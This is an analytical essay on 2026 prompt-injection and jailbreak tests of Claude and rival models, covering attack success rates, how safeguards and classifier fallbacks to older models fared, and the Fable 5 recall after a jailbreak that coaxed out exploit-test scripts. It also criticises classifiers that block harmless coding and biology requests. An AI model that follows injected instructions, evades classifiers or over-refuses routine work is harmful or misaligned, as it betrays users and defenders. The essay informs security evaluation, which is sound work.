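| Test | Newer model in place of the older, safeguards off | Safeguards added to the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 | 13.8% to 8.0% | 8.0% to 1.4% |
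| February 2026, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 5.06% to 0.49% | 0.49% to 0.08% |
| July 2026, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 31.5% to 3.70% | 3.70% to 0% |
| September 2026, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 6.04% to 2.64% | 2.64% to 0% |

In November 2025, improved safeguards accounted for most of the drop in the attack rate. They lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, whereas the safeguards from the August preview lowered it only to 7.6%. In February 2026, the change of model reduced the rate tenfold, more than the sixfold reduction from the safeguards.

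The July test is more informative, because Anthropic ran the older model with auto mode too. Each model faced 1,290 attempts. Without safeguards, about 406 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 48 against Opus 5. With auto mode, one succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. Mythos 5 went from about 383 successes to none. So auto mode protected models that were easy to hijack about as well as it protected Opus 5, and once it was on, the better training made no measurable difference. (One success in 1,290 against none could easily be chance.)

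The training still matters if the safeguards fail. Judging by these rates, an attacker who got past auto mode would succeed about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. The difference may not all be due to safety training, since the models also differ in other ways, but greater capability probably isn't the explanation, given how badly Mythos 5 did.

The July and September tests give no browser rate for the scan alone, so it is hard to tell how much of auto mode's protection comes from the scan and how much from the action check. In July, Anthropic measured the scan alone on Opus 4.8 in other settings, where it cut successful attempts by about 70% for coding agents but only 28% for agents that operate a computer through its screen. If the scan did no better in the browser, the action check must have stopped nearly everything that remained, but that is only a guess because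 the attacks were different. The missing browser rate matters to anyone who uses Cowork with auto mode off, because they have only the scan.

Stricter safeguards also tend to raise more false alarms, which attack success rates don't measure. In February, Anthropic replaced its scan with a new version that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. Attackers broke Opus 4.6 in one of 389 scenarios with the old version and in three with the new one. That seems a sensible trade, since people are likely to switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them.

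### When a safeguard hands the task to a weaker model

The September results for Fable 5.1 understate the effect of its training because Anthropic left its misuse classifiers on, as in the coding test described earlier, and these sometimes passed a task to an older model. Anthropic reports that 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks came after the classifiers had done this, 20 of them against Opus 4.8.

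From the published shares one can work out approximate rates for each model:

| Model that handled the attempt | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | about 920 | 8 (0.9%) |
| Opus 5 | about 55 | 1 (2%) |
| Opus 4.8 | about 120 | 20 (17%) |

The attempts weren't assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of task that triggered a fallback. The pattern is still clear enough, and the only attack that beat auto mode in September, against the older Fable 5, also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

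*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card on LessWrong, argues that users should be able to let a task fail, or at least fall back to Opus 5, rather than have Opus 4.8 finish it. This seems right, because a failed task is usually much better than a hijacked one when an agent has access to a mailbox. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### What zero of 129 supports

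The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on. Even then, a run of 129 scenarios without a failure can't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose that ten attempts would be enough to break a share $p$ of all scenarios of this kind. The chance that 129 independently chosen scenarios all hold is then $(1-p)^{129}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

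$$(1-p)^{129}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/129}\approx 2.3\%$$

When no attacks succeed, dividing three by the number of scenarios gives an approximate upper bound on the attack success rate. The September result, zero of 110, gives a bound of 2.7%. Anthropic also got zero when it ran Opus 5 on the July scenarios without extended thinking, but that run doesn't double the sample because it reused the same scenarios.

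If the email assistant's situation resembled the test, a stranger who tried ten attacks on each of a thousand companies might hijack anywhere from 0 to 23 assistants. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one scenario in a thousand is breakable, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

The calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of what real attackers will do, but Anthropic chose them. For the September test, red-teamers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused those attacks on newer models. Nobody improved the attacks after studying how auto mode had blocked them. An adaptive attacker would do that, so the bound doesn't cover adaptive attackers or kinds of attack that weren't included in the test.

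Researchers outside Anthropic have also found attacks that work. About two weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make Cowork send a user's confidential files to an attacker, according to VentureBeat. The data left through Anthropic's own web domain, which Cowork was allowed to contact, much as EchoLeak's data left through an approved Microsoft service. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, which had a 1.4% rate in the browser test. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome came in August 2026, weeks after the Opus 5 results, although it reportedly defeated the mode in which Claude asks for approval, not auto mode. The forged click in the same extension would not show up in these rates.

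The zero is still some evidence that auto mode works, because the attacks it stopped succeeded hundreds of times against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 without safeguards. In September Anthropic also checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

### Coding and computer use against stronger attackers

Anthropic's other tests show that a low rate can rise quickly when the attacker improves. In these tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. The "computer use" rows cover agents that click and type in ordinary programs through the screen. All results are with extended thinking, and the safeguard is the scan without the action check.

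| Agent and test | Successful attempts, scan off | Scenarios broken, scan off | Successful attempts, scan on | Scenarios broken, scan on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | | |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
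| Opus 5, September 2026, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| **Computer use** | | | | |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 17.8% (first attempt) | 78.6% | 9.7% (first attempt) | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The coding rate for Opus 5 rose between July and September, probably because Anthropic began to count fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests. Gray Swan's stronger attacker then raised the success rate in the same scenarios from 2.68% to 90.93%. With the scan on, the rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and at least one attack succeeded in every scenario. The July figure of 0.18% was a poor guide to the risk five weeks later because it had depended on the attacker's limitations as well as on the product's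 defences.

Anthropic's reply, that such an attacker has far more knowledge and attempts than a real one, applies here too. In the same test, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. All the successes against it came through Opus 4.8. Many of the 2,826 requests belonged to the same scenarios, and a classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. If the requests had been independent and typical, the result would put the true attack success rate below about 0.1% for training alone against a strong attacker. It is still a good sign, and a test of Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched off would be very informative.

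A company can't tell from Claude's attack rates whether coding agents or computer-use agents are safer, because the tests used different attackers. VentureBeat concluded that narrow coding agents are much safer after treating Opus 4.6's 0% in coding and 17.8% in computer use as results of the same attack. But Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for the computer-use test, because Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had completely resisted the original. Against that original attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0%. By September, coding agents did worse than computer-use agents, again with different attackers. VentureBeat fairly points out, in Anthropic's favour, that OpenAI and Google didn't publish rates by type of agent and number of attempts at the time of its article.

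The computer-use figures come from very few scenarios. By the same kind of calculation as before, one broken scenario in 14 is compatible with a true share of broken scenarios of nearly 30%. The figures also had to be corrected after Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled as being without extended thinking had used it. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.39% of computer-use attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without extended thinking, and in September it reported 3.57%. Fallbacks may account for some of the change, but a developer who had turned thinking off to save money would have relied on a rate about one-ninth of the corrected one.

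### Which products this is enough for

These browser results support the weakest version of the claim, that training alone is not enough. When the models ran without safeguards, red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5, the most robust model in that test, in nine. Few companies would accept those rates for an agent logged in to an employee's accounts.

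The middle reading, that training plus safeguards is not enough, is wrong for some products. One example is a browser agent in auto mode that looks up public information, compares prices or fills in forms for the user to submit, without being logged in to anything valuable. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of scenarios, a successful attack would usually result in a bad answer or a few wasted minutes. Current training and safeguards are enough for such products, so the strongest reading, that no design using a current model is safe enough, is wrong for them too.

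*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes prompt injection as approaching solved and says that in practice users can assume their agents won't be hijacked. That is probably true for most individual users at the moment, because there have been so few confirmed victims. But the review also warns that attackers adapt, and that even an attack with a 0.1% success rate will eventually work if someone tries it a thousand times. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk.

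The email assistant is different because a single successful attack could be very harmful. Refuting the middle reading for such a product would require red-teamers to attack auto mode itself for a long time, adapt to what it blocks, and still gain nothing of value. The published browser tests don't include such an attack. The coding tests come closer, but they leave out the action check, and with the scan alone, the stronger attacker broke Opus 5 in every scenario. Until someone runs that test on the complete product, a company has better reason to trust an assistant that can only draft replies than one that sends them in auto mode.

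## A shared benchmark and how to read its attack rates

Anthropic's browser tests cover only Claude, and OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red cover only OpenAI's models, so a buyer can't use either to choose between the two companies. A fair comparison requires running the same attacks on every company's models. Gray Swan does this with a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Several AI developers helped to build it, as did two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. On the July 2026 version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance of hijacking GPT-5.6 Sol.

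### How Gray Swan collects the attacks

The attacks come from public competitions with prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each scenario, an agent is partway through an ordinary task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant writes part of what the agent will read next. The participant sees the whole conversation up to that point and tries to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one scenario, the goal is to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

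Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate, and attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5%, the highest. Participants still found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because real attackers rarely know as much about the conversation as the participants did.

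However, in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's answer also hid what had happened. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer hid the action in about half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the attempts where it took it, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its official rate of 0.5%. If an assistant forwards confidential mail to a stranger, the stranger has the mail even if the assistant mentions it afterwards, so 0.5% is too low to serve as an upper bound on harmful actions in such a product.

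For the benchmark, Gray Swan keeps attacks that work on several models. The July 2026 version had 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios, which cover coding, computer use and tool use (agents that call other software). The attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making a payment.

### Results from July and September 2026

The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

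| Model | July (28 scenarios) | September (37 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

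OpenAI reported the September figures for Astra and Sol, based on 1,810 attacks. Anthropic's figures are based on 1,804, so the two sets of attacks are probably almost the same. Most other companies' models in Anthropic's September comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later that month, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test Anthropic reports.

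Opus 5's attack rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in two months, although the model had not changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and in the September test Claude's misuse classifiers could also pass some requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 still scored 2.0% on the 28 old scenarios, it must have averaged about 13.5% on the nine new ones. Sol's rate rose too, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

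Fable 5.1's rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, according to Anthropic, and luck could easily have made that three or eight. Its failures were concentrated in computer use, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The email assistant might therefore be much safer if it reads mail through a software connection than if it clicks through a webmail page.

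### Comparing companies

Gray Swan tested Claude without the safeguards Anthropic has built against injections. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards, and Astra had safeguards enabled. The difference could only have helped Anthropic's competitors, so Claude's lead may be larger than the table shows.

Other problems could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Models that participants attacked in the competitions tend to score worse on the benchmark, because people had tailored the attacks to them. In July, Anthropic warned that this made Gemini 3.1 Pro's result not directly comparable, and by September it had dropped all such models from its report. A newer model may still share weaknesses with a related model that participants attacked. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models from the first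 competition. A model trained on those attacks might resist similar ones better without being much safer against new ones.

Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol is the safest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least safe. In OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, which TechRepublic reported, Luna did best and Sol worst. The differences in OpenAI's test were small, but a company that looked only at those figures might choose Luna, the cheapest model, and think it was also the safest.

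Without a shared test, models are even harder to compare. VentureBeat reported that by the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published injection tests on four kinds of agent, OpenAI had published tests on one, using known attacks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results against Gray Swan's automated attacker, but warns that this attacker trained against Claude models. The attacker has presumably learned Claude's weaknesses better than other models', which would make the other models look safer than they are.

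These problems probably can't explain all of the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol in July. A buyer should ignore the difference between Astra at 8.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% because it is so small.

### From one attempt to many

A buyer may know the attack success rate for one attempt and want to know what happens if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The attacker fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

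$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The next table compares this formula with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports them. (Anthropic has since dropped that benchmark because its models do too well on it.)

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
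|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is too pessimistic every time, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows with the number of attempts. The main reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, and there are $n$ scenarios, the benchmark estimates the average

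$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

This is lower than the formula's answer for the average $p$, unless all the scenarios are equally hard or there is only one attempt. Repeat successes in a scenario raise the rate per attempt but don't break any new scenarios, and extra attempts achieve nothing in a scenario the attacker can't break.

A simple model based on this explanation fits the figures for Opus 4.5 well. It assumes that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%. The attacker succeeds in 34.0% of scenarios within ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, and in 63% within 100 attempts. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, but the model matches three measurements with only two adjustable numbers.

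The same reasoning makes the result for Opus 5 less reassuring for some buyers. If attacks never worked in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the other, the average rates would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15, close to those measured for Opus 5. A company whose product resembled the weak scenario would then face a 58% chance of a hijack within 15 attempts, while one whose product resembled any other scenario would face none. The true pattern is probably less extreme, but the average still describes neither company well. Each should test its own set-up, since the benchmark can't show which group its product belongs to.

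In Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5, for example, about 0.55% of attempts succeeded against coding agents, and about the same share succeeded against computer-use agents. With 200 attempts per scenario, the formula predicts that about two-thirds of the scenarios in each test would break. Attackers actually broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios.

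The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes attackers learn nothing from their failures. And they can make more than 15 attempts. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

### From a rate to expected incidents

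Suppose a company gives 10,000 employees an email assistant, and each assistant reads one hostile message a month. Apart from the attack success rates, every figure in this example is invented. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for one attempt, the company should expect

$$10{,}000\times 0.002=20$$

hijacks a month. At the 3.1% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol it would expect 310. This calculation doesn't require the attempts to be independent, because averages add up either way.

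Whether 20 hijacks a month is acceptable depends on what each one costs.

| Average loss per hijack | Example | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | An employee notices an odd draft and deletes it | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | Security staff investigate and reset accounts | $100,000 |
| $1 million | Confidential contract terms reach a competitor | $20 million |

If the assistant saves $20 of working time per employee per month, it is worth $200,000 a month to the company. It then pays for itself as long as the average hijack costs less than $10,000. At $1 million per hijack, the attack success rate would have to fall to 0.002% to break even. A tester would need about 150,000 independent attempts with no successes to show a rate that low with 95% confidence, but the September benchmark contains only about 1,800 attacks.

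The company can lower its expected loss by choosing a better model, but limiting what a hijacked assistant can do usually lowers it more. In this example, replacing Sol with Opus 5 cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 15. Letting the assistant write drafts but not send them might move the company from the bottom row of the table to the top, which would cut the loss by a factor of 20,000. The example exaggerates the difference, but even a much smaller drop in the loss per hijack would help more than changing the model.

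The hijacks might also arrive unevenly, which the average of 20 doesn't show. That average would be a good forecast if 10,000 unconnected attackers each sent one untested message. But a single attacker can pay for access to the same model, practise until a message works and then send it to every employee. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on that model at least half the time. If the employees' assistants were set up like the attacker's practice copy, one such message could hijack about 5,000 of them in a morning, possibly after years with almost no incidents.

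### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks leaves out adaptive attackers, who would practise on the model being tested first. People wrote the listed attacks against other models, usually older ones, and nobody revises the attacks that fail on the new model.

A strong model can score very well on a fixed benchmark partly because few of the attacks were developed against models as strong as itself. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and reran them on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, but at least half of the 44 attacks that had originally broken it worked again. The rest had been developed against other models, many of them much easier to fool. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a vulnerable open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each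 of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Anthropic now leaves out models that participants had attacked, which makes the comparison fairer but means that every remaining model is tested only on attacks developed against other models.

Adapting the attacks made an even bigger difference against the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Two of the defences reword the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, adapting raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters in the study let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

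Keeping a defence secret didn't help much either. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked. People also did better than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

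For commercial models too, a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to the rate for attackers who adapt. But these results don't mean that 90% of adaptive attacks would succeed against Opus 5. Nasr and colleagues attacked research defences in isolation, and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They still recommend filters as a lightweight way to stop careless attackers. They also note that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when developers generated new attacks during the training itself. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red does this, so it may hold up better than MetaSecAlign did.

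Anthropic's September results contain a similar gap for a single commercial model. When Fable 5.1's classifiers passed requests to Opus 4.8 during Gray Swan's benchmark, an attack succeeded in one of 1,653 runs, or 0.06%. In the coding test with Gray Swan's automated attacker, the rate after such a fallback was 9.77%, about 160 times as high. The scenarios differed, although most of the requests passed to Opus 4.8 in the benchmark also came from coding tasks. The main difference was probably that the automated attacker had practised. If attackers in the email example could reach 9.77%, the company would have 977 hijacks a month instead of 20.

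In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) similarly thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper he relied on for the first point was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might avoid the problem. A fixed benchmark measures specific cases, and new cases keep appearing. The security firm PromptArmor, for example, advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a product to promote, but if its claim is right, the model resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks.

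A fixed benchmark is therefore better for rejecting a model than for approving one. GPT-5.6 Luna had a 43.9% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, though nobody had tailored them to it, and an adaptive attacker would presumably succeed at least as often. That result is enough for a company to decide against letting Luna both read and send email without further protection. The low scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 justify a more expensive test, in which skilled people attack the company's own assistant and revise their messages each time one fails.

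## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Gray Swan's benchmark covers prompt injections, not jailbreaks by a model's own users. In June 2026 the US government considered one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 serious enough to put export controls on the model three days after its release. In response, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone for almost three weeks.

### From release to recall and back

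Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model behind both finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. As with the later 5.2 versions, anyone could use Fable, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to secure software. Anthropic staff and outsiders had spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

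Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

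Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

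Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon had found

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to repair the flaws, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the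 repairs. Moussouris considers this routine defensive work. She thinks Anthropic can't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic describes the result in slightly more alarming terms, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw to confirm that the old code fails and the new code doesn't. An attacker can use the same script as a starting point against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

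Anthropic mainly argued that attackers could already get the same help from other models. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Dozens of security experts made a similar case in an open letter.

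The government's reasoning is known mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models didn't reach the level Mythos had set, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration so that the national security agencies could prepare their defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

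Earlier disputes, including one over which foreign companies could use Mythos, had also created distrust. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export controls, asked whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers very little. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have made Fable 5 do, because Amazon had used known and planted flaws, some of which weaker models could be expected to find. A better test would use the same technique on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5 finds them too.

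Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion is important because it belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but this account of its opinion comes from Anthropic. The officials' worry was reasonable, but nobody could have investigated it in 90 minutes.

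*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points to a more serious finding that was already public in Fable 5's system card. The UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the Institute's result is better evidence than Amazon's that a skilled team could get past all the safeguards, including the classifiers.

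According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that this was probably impossible for any model. If the government had held to that standard, no company could have sold a capable model, and the claim that no design is safe enough would have been true almost by definition. The government instead accepted a classifier that blocks the reported technique nearly every time.

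### What the classifiers block

The developer decides how suspicious a request or an answer must look before a classifier blocks it. This is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
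| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system to test it | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing repairs | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. It deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak Amazon found falls within the margin, meaning that it got past a block on requests that were probably harmless.

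The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This figure covers only one known technique, and attack methods can improve quickly. CNAS recounts that 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in tests published in January 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack, and in April it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That was another company's model, so the comparison is loose, but the January result doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers would withstand attacks developed later in the year.

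When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, as in the tests of Fable 5.1. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user who tries Amazon's technique may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. If Anthropic is right that the finding was harmless, the new block protects the public from very little, and its main benefit may have been to satisfy the government.

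### False alarms

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admits. Even a small rate of false alarms matters when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. (All of these figures are invented.)

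| | Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The classifier raises about 5,100 alerts, and the share of them that are real is

$$\frac{0.99\times 100}{0.99\times 100+0.005\times 999{,}900}\approx 1.9\%$$

So about 98% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong, even though it classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly. Catching 99.9% of malicious requests instead of 99% would hardly change this. Halving the false alarms would nearly double the share of alerts that are real, to 3.8%.

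A company therefore can't sensibly ban someone for a single alert, but repeated alerts are more informative. An alert is 198 times as likely for a malicious request as for a harmless one (0.99 divided by 0.005), so each independent alert multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 198. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, the odds are still about 50 to 1 that the user is innocent after one alert, and about 4 to 1 that the user is malicious after two. But a person who tests software for a living may set off the classifier every day, so their alerts aren't independent. A rule based on repeated alerts would tend to punish the defenders who use the model most.

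Developers also have to decide how strict to be. Suppose a stricter setting raises the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 99%, and the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Among the same million requests, it stops four more malicious ones and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra malicious request stopped. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, stopping one more malicious request takes up about 83 hours of other people's time. That is worth it if the request would have helped someone shut down a power grid, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from a weaker model.

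Users have complained a great deal. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so organisations that can't get Mythos are left with a slower or weaker tool. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the classifier moved its author from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking for recent research on jailbreaks.

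The blocking was worse in biology. At launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, because its tests had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. In August it rewrote its biology classifier's rules and cut the number of blocked questions by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If people asked similar questions before and after the change, Anthropic now thinks it can safely answer most of the questions it had blocked. Such blocks can hurt a patient trying to understand a lab result, and attack success rates don't measure them.

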